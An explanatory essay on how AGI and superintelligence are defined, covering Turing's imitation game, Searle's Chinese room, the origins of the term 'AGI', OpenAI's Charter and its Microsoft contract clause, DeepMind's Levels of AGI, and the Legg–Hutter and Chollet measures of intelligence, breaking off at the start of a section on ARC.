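# Definitions of AGI and superintelligence, and the difference between knowing how to build AGI and being able to reach it

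## Where the terms come from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad ability at roughly human level or above. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) means an AI system that exceeds humans at all, or virtually all, cognitive tasks. The leading AI companies have made AGI their goal, and in September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its newest model might already have reached it or come close. No agreed definition exists to check such a claim against. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

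The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which handles one kind of task. A chess engine, for example, cannot draft a letter. A large language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and that training alone produces a program that can translate, write code or explain a contract. Such breadth is different from skill. Musser illustrates the difference with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but does nothing else, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Most people who speak of AGI mean a system with both breadth and a high level of skill, but the two tend not to develop together. AISafety.info, a project that writes introductions to AI safety, expects AI to be vastly superhuman at some important tasks while it is still weaker than people at others. If AI develops that unevenly, there is no single point at which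 it reaches "human level".

A definition also needs to separate capability, which is what a system can do when tested, from deployment, which is its use in work and daily life. A hospital may not use a good diagnostic program because its insurer won't cover it, and a firm may use a chatbot for customer complaints even though it handles them badly. So we can't infer a system's capability from its number of users, or how much it has changed work from a test score.

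### From thinking machines to "AGI"

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a question about a game. He argued that if ordinary usage fixed the meanings of "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle the original question, which he considered absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the man played.

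Turing's game made the question more precise, but a machine succeeds at it by resembling a person, so it has to hide whatever it does better than people. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the sum wrong by a hundred, perhaps on purpose. A machine might also do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it wouldn't matter if a machine could play the game well. Success would therefore be evidence of intelligence, but failing the game would prove little about whether a machine can think.

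The founders of AI wanted to build machines with broad, human-like intelligence. Their early projects failed to produce one, and in the 1970s and 1980s mainstream AI research turned to programs for particular domains, according to AI researcher Pei Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last revised February 2026).

The term "strong AI", which many people still use as a synonym for AGI, dates from those years but first meant something else. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", with real understanding. He argued against strong AI with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule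 book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, identifying them only by shape. He becomes so good at this that readers outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing more than the man has, so by Searle's argument it does not understand Chinese either.

Some critics answered that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book and paper. Searle replied that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he would understand no more than before. His critics could say that this begs the question, as he said of their answer. For the definition of AGI, this dispute matters less than the set-up of the thought experiment. Searle stipulates that the performance is perfect, so no test score could decide between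 him and his opponents. A system could therefore meet every performance standard for AGI and still leave open whether strong AI, in his sense, is true.

The term "artificial general intelligence" has two separate origins. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, Mark Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant AI systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used at almost any point in industry or war that would otherwise require human thinking. They need not be conscious or resemble the brain, as long as they can replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

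Hardly anyone picked up Gubrud's phrase. Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* describes how it was coined a second time. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, he explained that this title was too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name, but the book came out under it (in 2005 by his account, in 2006 by Wang's). He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

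The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided that term partly because Searle had given it another meaning, and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly dismissive of programs like the chess machine Deep Blue. Many of the researchers who adopted the term "AGI" did not consider its aim new. Wang writes that for them, AGI is simply the original "AI", with a "G" added to distinguish it from the problem-specific work that had come to be called AI.

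The term's two origins gave it two different meanings, and the difference persists. Gubrud's definition is about replacing human workers, so humans supply both the list of tasks and the standard. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later volume on the field's foundations, describe intelligence as a general-purpose capability, "not restricted to any narrow collection of problems or domains", which extends to fundamentally new areas. Their description doesn't specify a human level of performance. OpenAI's charter, like Gubrud's definition, uses a human standard, since it refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The idea of superintelligence is older than either definition and goes back to the "ultraintelligent machine" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965.

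### Five questions about one tax return

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This forecast specifies the task (typed conversation on any subject), the comparator (the person in the other room), the rate of success (a wrong verdict at least three times in ten), the means (so much storage) and the evidence (what an average interrogator concludes in five minutes). Most later definitions of AGI are vaguer on at least one of these five points, and many arguments about whether a system "can do" something come from that vagueness.

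For example, suppose someone tests an AI system by having it prepare 1,000 past tax returns from ordinary households. (All the figures here are invented.) The system gets 920 of them right to the last digit. The median adult, working alone, gets 800 right, and a professional preparer gets 950. An assistant scans each household's papers for the system. A harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions, provides a calculator and the current tax tables. The system works through every return many times and takes the most common answer, so computing costs $300 a return, while the professional charges $200.

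A definition has to specify which tasks count. If preparing a tax return means filling in the form from a complete folder of papers, the system can do it. But a human preparer also notices that a bank statement is missing and calls the client, decides whether a spare room is an office, and answers the tax inspector's letter. The system does none of these, so on this wider reading it cannot prepare a tax return. The range of tasks is just as unclear for AGI. The jasmi.news newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)* asks whether a "cognitive" task means doing one's taxes, writing a poem, negotiating a salary or falling in love. Older standards also included physical tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon grease a car and play office politics, and the later "coffee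 test", which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

Even the word "general" has several readings. Wang notes that critics sometimes take it to mean solving all problems, which no AGI researcher has proposed. A common reading is solving every problem that humans can solve. The tax return is then one item on an immense list, and a definition must also say how much of the list a system has to pass. In 2007, Wang and Goertzel instead took "general" to mean the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". On their reading, 920 correct returns hardly matter, because the question is whether the system could learn the tax law of a country that was new to it.

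The effect of the choice of comparator is the easiest to see in the numbers. The same system beats the median adult by 120 returns and loses to the professional by 30. The result also depends on the conditions each comparator works under. The median adult might well beat 920 with a commercial tax program, and an accounting firm, where a second person checks the first one's work, almost certainly would.

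A definition also has to settle how reliable the system must be. This system gets 92 per cent of returns right on average, so a threshold of 90 per cent would admit it and one of 99 per cent would exclude it. If its errors are independent, someone who relies on it for ten clients has only about a 43 per cent chance (0.92¹⁰) of getting all ten returns right. But the errors might be concentrated in one group. For example, the system might fail on all 80 households with income from abroad and get every other return right. Its average would still be 92 per cent, so a definition that mentions only the average would treat it the same as a system whose errors are independent.

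The verdict also depends on cost and help. The system counts as able under a definition that ignores price, but not under one that requires it to do the work more cheaply than a person, since the system costs $300 and the person $200. Because the system had help, the test may have measured the ability of the model, of the model with its harness, or of the whole arrangement, including the assistant at the scanner. If a definition requires the model to work alone, there is so far no reason to think it can. People get help as well, and a rule that bars the machine from using a calculator should also bar the preparer from using one.

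A definition also has to settle what counts as evidence. The test used past returns, and some of them, or close copies, may have been in the model's training data. A cautious judge might ask for fresh returns under a law that passed last month, or for a year of real filings that survive an audit. No such evidence exists for this system, so the verdict is "not shown" rather than "passes" or "fails". If the tax office refuses to accept returns from machines, the audit can never take place, and a definition that accepts only audited filings as proof implicitly makes deployment a condition of capability. A single impressive demonstration, on the other hand, is too little evidence. Wang warns that claims about a system's capability often rest on one instance, with no proof of proficiency in most cases. He also sorts AGI projects by the side of human intelligence they try to reproduce, from the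 structure of the brain through outward behaviour and problem-solving to general principles of rationality. Someone trying to reproduce brain structure would not accept any number of correct tax returns as evidence.

The five questions have two possible answers each, which makes 32 definitions. With the lenient and strict answers above, this system meets exactly one of them. Two people can therefore agree on every figure in the test and still disagree about whether the system can prepare a tax return.

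### Transformative AI

The related term "transformative AI" avoids most of these questions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines it by its effect on society, as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial ..." (quoted by jasmi.news). The definition doesn't compare the system's abilities with a human's or list tasks it must perform. Karnofsky meant to include systems that lack many human abilities but still change the world, for instance by automating research and development. A program that prepared every tax return in a country without error would put a profession out of work, but its effect on society would be far too small to qualify.

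Paraphrases of transformative AI can easily lose its difference from AGI. AISafety.info gives Karnofsky's definition, but first describes transformative AI as any AI "powerful enough to transform society", which again defines it by capability. An extremely capable system kept in a laboratory, with no effect on anything outside, would fit that description but not Karnofsky's definition, which requires effects on the outside world.

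## AGI defined by the work a system can do

The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People already do this work for pay, so the tasks and the standard for judging a system seem to exist already. But each phrase can be read in several ways, and a system can meet the definition under one reading and fail it under another.

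### The Charter's definition, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that works well only while a person steers it. A program that drafts flawless contracts when a lawyer asks, then waits for the next request, probably doesn't qualify. But the Charter doesn't specify how long a system must work without instructions, whether an afternoon or a year. It is also unclear whether the phrase refers to what the system could do or to how its owner runs it. If a company builds a system that could work alone for months but, for safety, has a person approve every step, the company has AGI on the first reading but not on the second.

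The plural "systems" causes a similar problem, because a thousand specialised programs, each better than people at one occupation, might together outperform humans at most work without any of them being general. The singular "a highly autonomous system" excludes this case. OpenAI has used that wording too, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*.

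"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans, or whether speed and cost count as well as quality. Taken literally, it also excludes systems that only equal people. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a definition that they call similar to the Charter's, but they accept performance "at or above human level". They also emphasise measurable task performance over the autonomous pursuit of goals, so the contract-drafting program would have one fewer obstacle to qualifying as AGI.

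"Most economically valuable work" is the hardest phrase to apply, because someone has to choose what to count. Suppose an economy consists of 1,000 different tasks, for which employers pay $100 billion a year in wages. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Kind of work | Tasks | Wages per year | Does the system outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical work and customer service | 450 | $20 billion | Yes |
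| Translation, routine writing and programming | 150 | $20 billion | Yes |
| Management, negotiation and professional advice | 150 | $35 billion | No |
| Care, building and repair | 250 | $25 billion | No |

Suppose a system can do 600 out of 1,000 tasks, and those 600 account for $40 billion of the $100 billion paid in wages. It can do "most" of the work if we count tasks, but not if we count wages. The number of tasks depends on how finely the work is divided, so splitting customer service into 50 more tasks would raise the system's score without changing what it can do. Counting wages avoids that problem, but it gives a lot of weight to work the labour market pays well and none to unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

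Whether the system qualifies as AGI also depends on whether physical work counts. Without care, building and repair, the system does $40 billion of the $75 billion of work, or 53 per cent, so it also passes when work is measured by wages. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include robotics, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. But OpenAI's definition dates from 2018, when the division was still open, so the closure is weak evidence of what the definition was meant to cover.

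Wages also change once firms use the system. If it does the work in the first two groups for a tenth of the old price, the same amount of work is worth $4 billion instead of $40 billion. The system's share of non-physical work then falls from 53 to 10 per cent, although its abilities haven't changed. Anyone who defines AGI by economic value therefore has to use prices from a fixed base year.

OpenAI has not kept to one description either. Its undated web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. When it announced Microsoft's first investment, OpenAI (2019) wrote that an AGI would be able to master a field to the level of a world expert, and would master more fields than any one human. A system that did every job in the economy slightly better than the average worker would meet the Charter's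 definition on an ordinary reading, but would fall far short of the 2019 description.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and her colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, including the one in OpenAI's Charter. They like that the Charter's definition focuses on what a system achieves, whatever the mechanism, but they object that some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. They also object that a definition based on economic value seems to require deployment, and a capable system may earn nothing for legal, ethical or social reasons.

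The second objection is less convincing than the first. In the Charter, "economically valuable" describes the work, which has value whether or not a machine is ever used to do it. A trial could show that a system outperforms accountants before any firm buys it. The objection would apply to a definition based on what the system earns.

Morris and colleagues propose six principles for a better definition. It should be based on what a system can do rather than the processes behind it, so AGI doesn't require consciousness or human-like understanding. It should require both generality and performance, because a system that can attempt everything but is often wrong isn't good enough. The tasks should be cognitive, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. Physical skills add to a system's generality, but AGI doesn't require them.

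The fourth principle is that a system that succeeds in tests is an AGI even if nobody deploys it. The tests should have "ecological validity", meaning that they resemble tasks people value in real life, even if those are hard to score automatically. A definition should also mark out stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint, much as the car industry has levels of driving automation.

Potential and deployment are hard to separate in practice. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in theory because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But most users cannot write instructions that get its best results, so the system may only be "Competent" when they use it. A test that resembles real use would therefore also have to specify the user.

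Each level of performance has a narrow version, for a clearly scoped set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
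| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Level 0 covers tools without AI, such as calculator software. A general system at Level 5 counts as artificial superintelligence.

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent AGI" therefore has to match the median translator at translating, the median accountant at keeping accounts and the median programmer at programming, and so on across most cognitive tasks, which no single person can do. Morris and colleagues think this level best fits many earlier ideas of AGI.

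To earn a level, a system must reach its standard on "most" tasks, so the rating depends on what "most" means, as it does under the Charter. For example, suppose a benchmark has 100 cognitive tasks (the numbers are again invented). A system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 60 of them and at least the 50th percentile on 85, and it beats an unskilled person on 97. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means 80 per cent, the system is a Competent AGI, and if it means 90 per cent, only an Emerging one. "Levels of AGI" suggests that the right share is "a very high percentage" but probably not 100, and gives no figure. It also offers no benchmark, because building one is complex and a range of people should have a say in it.

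*Levels of AGI* (2023) describes what a benchmark for AGI would need. Nobody can list every task that a general intelligence could do, so testers should be able to keep adding new ones. A single task that people can typically do and the system can't is enough to rule it out as an AGI at a given level. Passing most of the benchmark, including tasks added later, would be good enough evidence that it is one. Testers must also decide which tools the humans in the comparison may use. A self-driving car, for example, should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative to the car. More than two years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, still found that existing benchmarks miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

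### Autonomy as a separate scale

The Charter makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI, whereas Morris and colleagues rate it separately on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, a person does everything. At level 1, AI is a tool for small sub-tasks. At level 2, it is a consultant that takes on a substantial role when someone calls on it, and at level 3 it collaborates with a person on equal terms. At level 4, the AI leads the work while a person gives guidance and feedback or does sub-tasks, and at level 5 it is fully autonomous.

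Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but nobody has to use them. A school might keep AI out of an exam, for example, however good the AI is. Rating capability and autonomy separately makes it easy to describe a system that needs approval for every step, which was hard to classify under the Charter. Such a system may be an Expert AGI that its owner uses as a consultant. Separate ratings also make risk easier to discuss, since the same model can be much more dangerous when it acts without supervision.

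According to "Levels of AGI", full autonomy will probably become workable only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, partly because an autonomous system has to know when to consult people. If that is right, "highly autonomous" implies a high standard of performance, which would be a reason to equate the OpenAI Charter's definition with Exceptional AGI, as the paper does. "Outperform humans" doesn't by itself require performance at the 99th percentile, and on a lenient reading a system only has to beat the median worker.

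### How broad is "general"?

The table of levels has five grades of performance above Level 0 but only two of breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees. To forecast a system's impact, they argue, we need to know how narrow or general it is. They propose a scale with six steps:

- G.0: the system can do no task in any domain.
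- G.1: it masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer the skill even to closely related ones.
- G.2: it masters a group of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works across several domains that need different cognitive abilities, for example language and logic.
- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

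They put the Go program AlphaGo at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving cars at G.2, because driving takes many skills. Both would count as narrow in the two-column table.

Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, which can vary by degree. Only their table makes it a yes-or-no property. The criticism is right, but the finer scale still has difficulties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at G.3, and distinguish them instead by their autonomy, the complexity of the goals they can pursue and their effect on their environment. The finer scale also makes the counting problem more visible without solving it, because the step from G.3 to G.4 depends on what counts as a "majority" of domains, and someone still has to decide how to divide up human cognition and how to weigh the parts.

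### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, finds the term AGI imprecise and prefers "powerful AI", which he described in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use the same tools as a person working remotely, such as video, a keyboard and the internet. It can work on its own to complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computing resources used to train it can run millions of copies, which work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either independently or together.

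This definition goes beyond the Charter by setting the standard at a Nobel Prize winner, whereas the Charter's standard could be an ordinary worker. The Charter also omits speed and the number of copies, which matter a great deal for the effect on the world because a million copies at ten times human speed do as much in an hour as ten million people. But the Charter requires a wider range of work. A system could be brilliant at biology and mathematics and still be worse than people at the jobs that make up most of an economy.

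The number of copies also differs from the other requirements because it depends on hardware. If a fire destroyed most of the data centre, the model would keep its abilities but no longer fit Amodei's description.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

The meaning of AGI was also a commercial question for OpenAI and Microsoft, because their deal was meant to exclude AGI itself. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Fortune (2019) quoted OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman as saying that the company could choose whether to license any given technology.

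The six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, according to a passage on OpenAI's website that VentureBeat quoted. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover any system the board decided was AGI. The board would be applying the Charter's definition, which leaves questions open, and its decision would release its own organisation from obligations to an investor.

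Such an agreement needs a more concrete test, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a test in 2023. The agreement was not public, and the report relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. As Willison quotes it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

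Other press accounts of the same report describe the definition differently. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* reports that a model would count as AGI as soon as it generates at least $100 billion in profit, which requires actual profit rather than the ability to generate it. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the systems must both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate the returns. Without the text of the contract, we can't tell which account is accurate.

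The profits had a "maximum" because OpenAI capped its investors' returns when it set up its for-profit company. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

### Can a profit figure define a capability?

A profit figure is useful in a contract because accountants can check it, whereas no one can audit whether a system outperforms humans at most work. It also prevented OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI before the early investors had received their full return.

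However, the profit test is a poor definition of a capability, because it can include narrow systems and exclude general ones. A company could make $100 billion with a narrow product, such as a program that only chooses advertisements. A system that outdoes people at every job might earn nothing, because its developer gives it away, a government bans its sale, or rivals with equally good systems push the price down to the cost of running it. If two companies own identical systems and only one of them has a monopoly, only that company's system might count as AGI. The additional condition in The Decoder's account would exclude the advertising program, but the system that earns no profit still wouldn't count as AGI.

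The size of the threshold is also unrelated to the system's ability. If investors put in $1 billion and may earn at most 100 times that amount, the threshold is $100 billion. If the negotiated cap had been 20 times, the threshold would be $20 billion, and the same software would reach "AGI" sooner.

If the word "ability" is taken literally, a system could meet the definition by being able to generate $100 billion in profit, even if its owner never sells it. Potential profit is closer to capability than actual profit, which is easy to check but a poor measure of what a system can do. But potential profit is hard to check, because someone would have to estimate what the system would earn, at what prices, against which competitors and over how many years. Experts could disagree about that as much as they do about AGI.

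According to heise online, the AGI clause was intended to prevent Microsoft from misusing the technology. OpenAI expected to lose around $5 billion in 2024, and The Decoder reported that it did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the test required actual profits, OpenAI could have built a system that met the Charter's definition years before the contract recognised it, and Microsoft would have kept its access during the period the clause was meant to cover.

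### From an expert panel to fixed dates

Under a new agreement the companies made in October 2025, OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would sit on the panel or what standard the panel would apply. Willison quotes a joint statement from February 2026 in which the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged but did not say what it was.

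Less depended on the panel's verdict than had depended on the board's. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, but three other terms were still tied to AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to offering it to developers through its Azure cloud service, until AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

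On 27 April 2026, the companies replaced most of this with fixed terms. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published nearly identical statements, neither of which mentions AGI. Microsoft keeps its licence for models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". A press report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, puts the share at 20 per cent and describes that phrase as an apparent reference to the AGI clause.

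Willison and The Verge, which he cites, both conclude that the clause is no longer in effect. Neither company announced this explicitly, but the inference is strong for the exclusive licence and the payments. The April statements don't mention the rights to research methods, so it is not publicly clear whether those rights can still end early if a panel verifies AGI, or whether the panel still has any role.

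## AGI defined by learning ability and by cognitive profile

A test of what work a system can do doesn't show how the system came to do it. One system may have learned bookkeeping in an afternoon, while engineers spent years programming another to do only bookkeeping. Both could get the same mark, but only the first is likely to cope with a different job. For this reason, some researchers define intelligence by how well a system handles what is new to it. Others test its mental abilities one by one, as a psychologist would test a person's.

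### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "Artificial General Intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed those definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula.

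In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. The agent then sees the coins and gets a reward of 1 if it guessed correctly and 0 otherwise. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

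The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and that never pays out more than 1 in total.
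- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

The formula needs weights because E contains infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits equally well and gives 58. With these weights, an agent that prefers simple explanations should do better on average than one that doesn't.

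Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game described by a 2-bit program and a board game described by a 5-bit program. The guessing game gets a weight of 2⁻², or 1/4, and the board game gets a weight of 2⁻⁵, or 1/32. These numbers are invented, and real programs would be far longer.

| Agent | Reward in guessing game | Reward in board game | Unweighted sum | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
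| Specialist | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1/4 + 0.9/32 = 0.053 |
| Learner | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8/4 + 0.2/32 = 0.206 |

The two agents collect the same reward, but the learner's universal intelligence is almost four times as high. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to the chess computer Deep Blue, which does extremely well at chess but badly almost everywhere else. Chess is complex, so it has little weight in the measure. A very basic program that records which action earned a reward after each observation would score higher than Deep Blue.

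The formula scores systems on a scale but doesn't specify the score at which one becomes an AGI. A human's score would be an obvious threshold, but nobody knows what it is. Legg and Hutter suspect that it may not be very high compared with the scores of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score.

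### Objections to the formula

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, though no finite number of tests can confirm that a sequence has none. If randomness were defined by a list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. For a practical test of intelligence, Legg and Hutter propose trying an agent on a large sample of environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They call the original measure "only asymptotically computable", which means a calculation can get ever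 closer to the true value without reaching it.

I think the reply successfully defends the definition, but a practical test that uses a different complexity measure gives different weights, and no one can calculate exactly how different they are.

The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem. A program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Switching machines changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little for long programs but a lot for the short ones that have most of the weight. In the toy case, another machine might have the board game built in, so that the board game takes 2 bits and the guessing game takes 5. The specialist would then score 0.228 and the learner 0.075, which reverses their ranking.

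Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change in this way. They suggest allowing only simple reference machines and expect the choice among those to matter little for highly intelligent agents, though they admit that no elegant solution exists. Their expectation is plausible for an agent that does well in nearly every environment, since it scores high whatever the weights are. It is less plausible for systems with uneven profiles, which are the ones people currently argue about.

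The weights would be controversial even if everyone agreed on a machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Preferring simple hypotheses may help with prediction, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments matters more. A program describing a hospital ward would be enormously long, so an agent's ability to run a ward would add almost nothing to its score.

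### Skill and the ability to acquire it

When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have used general abilities to learn it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that this inference fails for machines, because developers can give a machine skill by writing their own knowledge into it or by supplying unlimited training data. For example, a program could store the right action for a huge number of situations in a video game and look up the one most similar to the current situation. With enough data, it could play any video game well, but it would have almost no ability to deal with anything else.

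Chollet, then at Google, also gave the real example of OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days of OpenAI opening it to the public.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "the efficiency with which a learning system turns experience and priors into skill" at tasks it hasn't met before. Priors are what the system has at the start, before any training on the task. Schematically, each task contributes

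skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The full formula averages this over a chosen range of tasks, called the scope, and gives more weight to tasks we value more. It defines its terms using the shortest programs that solve a task. Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing given both the initial system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. If that program also works in the final test, the task involves no generalisation, and the system gets no credit for solving it.

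Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.9 at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs 0.2 units of experience and scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1.5. The other needs 0.8 units and scores 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5. The first is three times as intelligent by this measure, even though both are equally skilled.

Chollet's definition conflicts with Legg and Hutter's, under which even a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it worked in a huge range of environments. Under Chollet's definition, that table would score very poorly, because its makers would have put all the answers in beforehand. Neither formula can be computed exactly, because both depend on the lengths of shortest programs.

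### How ARC follows from the definition

Nobody can calculate the formula, so Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), intended to hold some of the formula's terms fixed.

An intelligence test needs a defined scope, and Chollet argued that human intelligence is general only within a limited range of tasks. He compared it to physical fitness, which helps a person run, swim and climb but doesn't help on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. He concluded that AI researchers should measure a human-like form of intelligence on tasks relevant to humans, and he rejected the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter proposed.

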